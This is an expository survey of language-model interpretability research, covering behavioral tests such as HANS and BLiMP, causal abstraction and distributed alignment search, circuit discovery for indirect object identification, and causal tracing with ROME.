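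McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test with 30,000 examples. The shortcuts give the right answer in half of them and the wrong one in the rest. Four models that did well on the standard test, including BERT, were nearly perfect on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain the models' failure.

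BERT never got the right answer when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet Goldberg found in 2019 that the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues inferred that BERT probably had the information and that the training examples had not made clear how to use it for inference. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set, BERT generally scored very well, although it did not always generalize to kinds of sentence missing from the additions.

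HANS supports behavioral testing, since behavior alone exposed the shortcuts. It also shows the limits of any single test, because researchers can rule out only the shortcuts they think of. Warstadt and colleagues advise against inferring humanlike knowledge from a good score on one BLiMP phenomenon. Their models usually noticed when a clause beginning with a word such as "what" lacked a necessary gap, but failed on closely related pairs in which a clause contained a gap it should not have. A model that had learned the rule would have done well on both. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) concedes that models may do well on a benchmark from 2020 without inferring structure as people do, and recommends building better pairs from more complex grammars.

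### Asking a model for its judgment

Linguists usually ask people whether a sentence is acceptable. Researchers can also question a language model, or they can measure the probabilities it assigns to words. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two methods. For example, a researcher can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare its probabilities for "is" and "are", or can quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Asking also tests whether the model can report on its own predictions.

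Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on sentence pairs from BLiMP and a similar collection. Comparing the probabilities a model gave the two sentences nearly always yielded higher accuracy than asking the model about them. The models that beat chance answered more accurately when the question showed both sentences than when it showed only one. The further a question was from plain word prediction, the less the answers matched the probabilities. They concluded that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the rule being tested.

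Hu and Levy connect this result to the linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does). They suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply, because a person given more time may correct a mistake but a language model can't. Hu and Levy reply that models can correct errors after seeing examples or writing out their reasoning. Their experiments covered only three styles of question and no chat models, because they couldn't get those models' probabilities. Newer models may be better at answering. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Johnsen in which models trained to follow instructions gave judgments that mostly reflected hierarchical structure.

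Leivada and colleagues have objected to minimal pairs themselves. People can judge a sentence without seeing a partner for comparison. If probability reveals grammar, they argue, some threshold should separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no such threshold need exist. They treat a sentence as the product of a message m and an attempt to put it into words, which goes wrong with a small probability ε. If K different errors are possible, an acceptable sentence s has a probability of about (1 − ε)P(m), and a version s′ with one error has about ε(1 − ε)P(m)/K. In a good minimal pair both express the same message, so P(m) cancels:

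P(s) / P(s′) ≈ K / ε

With invented values of ε = 0.01 and K = 10, the acceptable sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as its partner. But if one message has a probability of 10⁻¹² and another 10⁻¹⁶, the ungrammatical version of the common message (about 10⁻¹⁵) is more probable than the grammatical version of the rare one. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

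Hu and colleagues tested this account's predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they expected, probabilities separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly, while differences in probability within pairs correlated with differences in people's judgments. This is a convincing defense of comparing pairs, but it does not show how a model arrives at its preference, so the objection about shortcuts still stands.

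### What the tests imply about human language

Linguists disagree about whether a model that passed every such test would tell them anything about people. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer 25 commentators on their earlier article about language models and linguistics. In their commentary, Bolhuis and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language depends on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent hierarchy, as children do when they learn from a stream of sound, and that a grammar can be both probabilistic and hierarchical.

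The recurrent networks in Gulordava and colleagues' study support this reply, since they learned long-distance agreement without a built-in preference for grammatical structure. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* makes more limited use of such results. It argues that language models cannot explain actual human competence, but can serve as minimal models, which test claims about what is necessary or impossible. If a linguist claims that nobody could learn a rule without some innate principle, a network that learns the rule without it is evidence against the claim. The evidence is weaker if the network needed far more text than a child hears.

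Resnik and, in a separate commentary, Nair and Phillips raise a harder objection, based on Marr's levels. If a model and an English speaker both choose "open" after "The keys to the cabinet", they solve the same problem, but they may solve it by different procedures. Errors provide some evidence about procedures, but the results are mixed. In Gulordava and colleagues' study, the Italian speakers and the model tended to do poorly on the same sentences. But English speakers make many more agreement errors with plural attractors than with singular ones, and the 2016 recurrent network showed this difference only slightly.

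Futrell and Mahowald accept that language models have not matched linguistic theory in explaining human language, and that they do not always generalize as people do. They propose using the models to generate hypotheses about the brain, and point out that neural networks have already done this in vision research. As evidence that models represent hierarchical structure, they consider probes and causal interventions more important than behavioral tests, because probes and interventions begin to explain why a model produces its output.

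## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Behavioral tests cannot distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answer, so researchers trained in causal inference test an algorithm's intermediate steps. In the approach that Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their colleagues developed at Stanford, an explanation of a network consists of an algorithm and a mapping from each of its variables to a part of the network. The explanation is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. They call this relation between the algorithm and the network causal abstraction.

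For the example sentence, the algorithm might find the subject, record whether it is singular or plural, and choose the matching verb. These researchers would ask which part of the activations holds this record. They would then run the network on "The keys to the cabinet", replace that part with its value from "The key to the cabinet", and check whether the network now prefers "opens".

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, argue for this standard by noting that people already know all the low-level causes of a network's output, since anyone with the weights can trace every step of the arithmetic. However, people learn little from so much detail. A short algorithm is easy to understand, but it may be a "just-so" story unrelated to what the network does. Causal abstraction defines when the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the arithmetic.

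### Causal mediation analysis

The method descends partly from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and output.

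They studied gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2. In their worked example, a model that reads "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the proportional change in the ratio:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

A researcher measures a neuron's indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes "nurse" to "man" and holds the neuron at its original value. Vig and colleagues found that much of the bias passed through relatively few components. They were surprised that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, because the model is not linear.

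An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, sets a neuron to the value it takes for another input. The input that the network is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the replacement value is the source. A researcher who copies a value from "The key to the cabinet" knows that it came from a singular subject, whereas an invented value may not correspond to any subject.

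Mediation analysis measures how much a component contributes to an effect, without requiring a claim about what the component's value means. A neuron with a large indirect effect on the verb might carry the subject's number, the identity of the subject noun, or a verb the network has already chosen. Causal abstraction requires the researcher to choose one of these hypotheses and test it. *Causal Abstraction* treats mediation analysis as a special case in which the high-level algorithm is a chain of three variables.

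### Testing an algorithm against a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition that an algorithm must meet:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model, here the network, with a variable for every input, neuron and output. H is the high-level model, here the algorithm, with its own variables. An intervention i sets some of the network's variables to chosen values, and Lᵢ is the network under that intervention. Giving the network an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input variables. Run returns the value of every variable after the computation finishes. The function τ (tau) translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

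On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω covers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard analyze a small network for a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm has three variables besides its inputs. B₁ records whether x₁ = x₂, B₂ records whether x₃ = x₄, and C is "yes" when B₁ and B₂ agree.

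The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The neurons of the first hidden layer are:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the gap between x₁ and x₂, which we can call a, and h₃ + h₄ is the gap between x₃ and x₄, or b. The next layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The final weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is:

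y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". Under the proposed mapping, h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. Equal values within a pair mean "same", and the values are equal only when both are 0.

For the input (2, 2, 5, 7), the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 2). The gaps are 0 and 2, and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "no", which is correct because only one pair matches. The interchange intervention uses (1, 4, 6, 6) as the source, where h₁ and h₂ are 0 and 3. Putting these values into the run on (2, 2, 5, 7) changes the first hidden layer to (0, 3, 0, 2). The gaps are now 3 and 2, so the final ReLU receives 1 − 4.95 = −3.95 and returns 0, or "yes".

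The algorithm gives the same result. The matching intervention sets B₁ to "different" and leaves the inputs at (2, 2, 5, 7). B₂ is also "different", so the two agree and C is "yes". The network's "yes" is informative because the network outputs "no" for both inputs when it processes them normally, so copying an answer from one run to the other could not have produced it.

The intervention can distinguish algorithms that a behavioral test cannot. A rival algorithm might also record whether x₁ = x₂ but compute its answer directly from the four inputs, without using that record. Like the other algorithm, it would give the right answer for every input. But changing its record to "different" would leave its answer for (2, 2, 5, 7) at "no", whereas the network's output changed to "yes", so the rival fails under this mapping.

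The algorithm simplifies the network by omitting the second hidden layer, combining two neurons into one variable, and reducing many possible values to "same" or "different". *Causal Abstraction* proves that these three kinds of simplification are enough to build any mapping of this sort, and defends the last with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, an account of agreement should attribute "open" to a plural subject rather than to the word "keys", provided that other plural subjects have the same effect.

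The match is exact when every input is 0 or 1, the only values the original version of the algorithm accepts. It also holds for many other numbers, but not all. For (0, 200, 5, 6), the gaps are 200 and 1, and the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means "no", although neither pair matches. The network makes this mistake whenever one gap is more than 199 times the other and neither is 0. Over all numbers, the algorithm therefore describes even this tiny network only approximately.

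### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely meet the condition exactly, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, acknowledge. They therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With n test inputs and one source for each intervention, there are n² combinations of base b and source s:

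IIA = (1/n²) Σ [network's output for b, with the part from s = algorithm's output for b, with the variable from s]

The expression in square brackets is 1 when the two outputs are equal and 0 when they differ. An IIA of 1 means that every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted.

The score needs a baseline. Suppose half of the test sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, and a researcher swaps a part of the activations that has no effect on the verb. The algorithm correctly predicts no change whenever the base and source sentences have the same number, so this useless swap scores 50%.

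The choice of test sentences also determines which algorithms the score can distinguish. Swaps between "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" cannot distinguish a network that tracks the subject from one that tracks the first noun, because the subject is the first noun in both. The test also needs sources such as "Under the papers the key", where the two differ.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. A low score can mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher looked in the wrong place.

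### Distributed alignment search

The simplest alignment map gives each variable its own group of neurons. Large networks have far too many groups to test, and a variable may be spread across neurons that also carry other variables, so that no group corresponds to it alone. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs "true" only when its two inputs are both 1. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

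The algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ as separate variables and checks that both are 1. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the variable for x₁ from the source should turn the answer from "false" to "true". The hidden activations (h₁, h₂) are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". This result alone does not show that the network fails to follow the algorithm.

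But the weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden vectors back gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true". Each input has its own direction in the hidden layer, and neither direction lines up with a neuron.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, the intervention replaces h_b with:

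h* = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

R is the rotation and R⁻¹ undoes it. P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to 0, and P₀ does the reverse. The researcher uses the algorithm to work out the correct output for many combinations of base and source, then adjusts R by gradient descent until the network's outputs after the swap match as closely as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form that replaces the rotation with any learnable invertible function and sets aside leftover coordinates for activity that does not affect the output. Limiting the function is important because Sutter and colleagues have proved that, without any limit, almost any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for it. Researchers disagree about what this result implies.

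Geiger and colleagues trained small networks on the task with two pairs of objects, representing each object as a random vector, and the networks answered perfectly even for objects that were not in the training data. Geiger and colleagues then compared DAS with a search over groups of neurons, and with the assignment of whole neurons closest to the rotation DAS had learned. The table gives the highest IIA in the first hidden layer for three algorithms that all solve the task.

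| What the algorithm stores | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Closest assignment of whole neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The low score in the last row shows that DAS could not make just any correct algorithm fit. By the third layer, even the algorithm that stores both comparisons scored only about 0.5, presumably because the network had already combined them. The scores are the best of three attempts on the data used to learn the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to networks with random weights that performed the task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence in a very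 large network, where DAS can exploit more accidental structure.

Researchers can also be wrong about what a variable means even when the score is perfect. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. An algorithm that stored whether one word implies the other reached an IIA of 1.00. But when they searched for smaller parts within the same coordinates, these split almost perfectly (up to 0.98) into a record of one word and a record of the other. BERT had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the small networks found no record of the individual objects, so those networks had apparently stored the relation itself.

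### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca model

In DAS, the researcher must choose how many coordinates each variable occupies. Trying every size is impractical in Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters, because each activation has 4,096 coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns the size. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to take from the source, and training gradually pushes these weights toward 0 or 1. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

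They asked Alpaca to "say yes only if it costs between" two prices, and then gave it an amount. With limits of $1.30 and $8.55, the answer is "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly:

| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
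| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits together, as a single range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The algorithms never make mistakes but Alpaca does, so Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 is roughly the highest IIA to expect, though a swap can occasionally correct an error. The algorithms that compare the amount with a limit reached that level, and the other two fell well short. The algorithm that stores one comparison scored slightly higher than the one that stores both, but the two are compatible, because the first makes the other comparison in its last step.

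Tests in new settings provide better evidence than the original scores. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with price limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then applied it unchanged with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 for the old limits and 0.95 for the new ones. Rotations also worked when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", with an IIA of 0.83 in both cases, compared with a task accuracy of 0.84. A version of the model with random weights reached an IIA of up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, but its IIA fell to 0 on all of these tests. The result for Alpaca is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the search for a rotation.

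Wu and colleagues caution that an IIA of 1 would identify a correct causal structure but perhaps not the only one, and that a low IIA would not prove that a structure is absent. They also note that Boundless DAS might miss variables that the network stores in a highly nonlinear way, and that it can test only the algorithms that researchers think of.

### Which inputs an algorithm fits

A common complaint about IIA is that one average can hide very different kinds of failure. An algorithm for agreement with an IIA of 0.80 might fail on one swap in five for no obvious reason. Or it might score 0.95 on the 80% of swaps that involve no attractor and 0.20 on the rest, for the same average. In that case the network probably follows the algorithm in simple sentences and does something else when a noun such as "cabinet" comes between the subject and the verb.

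Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find these divisions without guessing them beforehand. They discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so that its mistakes on the task do not count against the explanation, and find a candidate alignment with DAS or a similar method. They then test every pair of inputs, with each input as the base and the other as the source, and link the pair if the network matches the algorithm both times. A search program looks for large groups of inputs, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

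The program selects inputs that agree with one another, so a high IIA within a bucket proves little. Li and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to and test it on new inputs. If the classifier succeeds, the division into buckets reflects something regular about the inputs or the network.

They demonstrated the method on a small version of GPT-2 trained to evaluate "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a simple comparison between two input symbols. They deliberately started with an algorithm that stored only the final answer. At one point in the network, DAS found coordinates for this answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, one where o₁ and o₂ were both true and one where they were not. Swapping the coordinates between inputs in the same group nearly always gave the output the algorithm predicted, but swapping them between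 groups often did not.

We would expect this pattern if the coordinates held only o₃. Suppose that in the base o₁ and o₂ are true and o₃ is false, while in the source all three are false. Copying the final answer from the source should give "false", but copying only o₃ leaves the base's true o₁ and o₂ in place, so the network outputs "true". If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, coordinates that hold only o₃ should score about 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. Li and colleagues added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and found that this variable split again into o₁ and o₂. They thus recovered the whole formula from a hypothesis that contained only the answer. They also ruled out "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which is true in exactly the same cases.

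The method works less automatically on ordinary language models, where nobody knows the correct algorithm in advance. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The algorithm under test stored the position of the relevant statement in the list. At layer 15, links joined only 24% of input pairs. The well-explained bucket mostly contained questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the other bucket mostly contained questions about the six in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by inspecting each position by hand. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features, reached 98%.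 The algorithm therefore explains well how the model finds statements near the ends of the list, but researchers need another account for the middle.

Li and colleagues' last experiment looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that stores which language people speak in a city. The best coordinates had an IIA of 14.3% on new inputs. Bucketing produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder that the algorithm explained very poorly. The two high scores are weak evidence, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so coordinates with no effect on the output would also score well. The failures between languages are better evidence, and support Li and colleagues' conclusion that these coordinates separate a few large groups of cities and do not represent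 language in general.

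## Localization, circuits and faithfulness

Causal abstraction starts with an algorithm and tests whether a network follows it. Many researchers instead start with a behavior, look for the parts of the network that produce it, and then work out what each part does. They call the search localization, and they call a subnetwork claimed to carry out the behavior a circuit. By this standard, explaining why a model writes "open" after "The keys to the cabinet" means finding the heads and neurons responsible and showing that they suffice, so that the model still prefers "open" when nothing else can contribute.

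The strongest reason to hold this standard is that it makes a large network manageable. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads and about 124 million weights. Nobody can follow all of these at once, but a person can study two dozen heads one by one. A list of parts also helps researchers predict when the model will fail and decide what to change to alter the behavior. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) credits Vig and colleagues' scores for neurons and heads with making this kind of research popular. Neuroscientists reason similarly from brain lesions, although the same reasoning misled researchers who tried it on a microprocessor.

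### Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers on all sides say that an explanation should be faithful, but they use the word in two ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, they imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlighted text affected the model's answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human judgment as a test of faithfulness, and add that anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation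 on sight would already understand the model.

Circuit researchers measure faithfulness by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking how closely the behavior of what remains matches the full model's. This is easy to compute, but it tests only one consequence of an accurate explanation. Suppose a model has two separate groups of heads that carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position before the verb, and either group alone is enough. A circuit containing only one group would match the model's behavior perfectly but leave out half the process.

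Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The example with two groups of heads violates it. They also argue that researchers should ask for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough, instead of whether a method is faithful or not. An explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it is wrong.

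### The dispute over attention weights

The first prominent dispute about faithfulness in natural language processing concerned attention. Before transformers became dominant, many systems processed a text with a recurrent network, gave each word an attention weight, and based their answer on the weighted average of the words' activations. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and presented the highlighted words as the reason for the answer.

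Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two predictions of this reading. The first was that words with high attention weights should also be important by two other measures: how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word, and how much the output changes when the word is removed. The agreement was weak. On film reviews, the average correlation between the rankings by attention and by sensitivity was 0.37 in a recurrent network and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Jain and Wallace suspected that the agreement was weak because a recurrent network's activation for one word can contain information about all the others.

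Second, different attention weights should lead to different answers. Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often found very different ones. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the substitutes emphasized "was", but the output stayed at 0.01, which meant "negative". Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference either. One exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicate the disease and moving attention away from them did change the answer.

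Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but not the conclusion drawn from the second. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand for each text, without finding a network that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unsurprising that many weightings lead to the same answer when reviews average 179 tokens and the output is a single number. They saw attention as one of several possible explanations.

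Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained networks to make the same predictions as an ordinary network while attending to different words. They found such networks, though the attention weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had inserted. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the original ones, they gave them to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. The table reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

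| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped the simple model on every task. The alternative weights helped as much only on the anemia task, and on both film tasks they were worse than equal weights. Ordinary attention weights therefore carry information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that equal weights barely harmed performance on two news datasets (0.960 against 0.964 on one), so those datasets could not be used to test claims about attention.

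Jain and Wallace showed that different attention heat maps can be compatible with the same answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this does not make the weights arbitrary. They disagreed partly because they applied different tests. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that Jain and Wallace compared explanations of similar decisions on the same input, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on comparing whole models. Neither side established that the highlighted words caused a particular answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work arguing that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites researchers who asked why anyone needs faithful attention weights when methods for measuring a word's importance already exist. Circuit researchers still look at attention to guess what a head does, but according to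 *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), they more often check the guess with interventions.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit concerns sentences that mention two people. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call this task indirect object identification (IOI). They tested GPT-2 small on prompts generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of prompts.

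Wang and colleagues searched backward from the output using what they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output for a similar prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to one chosen later component. If the preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the head was supplying that component with information that the preference depended on. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups.

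| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copy to detect the repetition and pass on the position |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | At the end of the prompt, read this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
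| Name movers (3) | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers (8) | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

The remaining nine heads belong to the first three groups. Together, the groups find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues tested many of these roles separately. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among these heads' top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Disrupting the input from the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads sent two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about that name's position, and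 the position signal had the larger effect.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues had to disable the other heads, which researchers call ablation. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts that used three different names in the same template. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps what all such prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name stands in a given position. They wrote F for the average logit difference, M for the full model, C for the circuit, and C∖K for the circuit without a set of heads K, and they set three criteria:

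- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should still match after losing the same heads.
- Minimality: for every head, there should be some K such that removing the head as well as K clearly changes the circuit's score. Every head passed, but for some the change was only about 1% of the full model's score.

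Completeness matters because of the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, since other heads took over the copying. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was at least as faithful as the full circuit, with a logit difference about 0.1 from the model's. But when they removed a whole group of heads from both the smaller circuit and the model, the circuit often failed while the model continued to do well.

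The full circuit did better on that comparison but failed the hardest version of the test. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and a search that added one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The first two methods found only small mismatches, but the search found mismatches of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score, usually with mixtures of heads from several groups that had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore suffices for most of the behavior under ordinary conditions, but it does not capture everything the model can use as a backup.

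Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model identifies "John" by detecting a repeated name, mentioning Mary twice should make it choose "John" more often. When they put an extra sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" instead had no such effect, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Their explanation covers the attention heads, but they left the feed-forward blocks untouched, although disabling every such block after the first destroyed the behavior.

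### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

In the same year, Meng and colleagues used localization to find where GPT models store facts, then changed those facts based on the result. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle" with confidence. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one activation to its value from the normal run. If the model then predicts "Seattle" again, the restored activation carries the information that the noise destroyed.

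Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the normal run, 0.10 in the noisy run and 0.60 after the restoration. The indirect effect of the restored activation is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Dividing by the whole loss gives the normalized recovery that Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes for experiments of this type:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

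Meng and colleagues found large effects at the last token of the subject, mainly in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. They concluded that these blocks look up facts about the subject. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), slightly changes the weights of one such block so that the model gives a different answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Successful edits at the traced location seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

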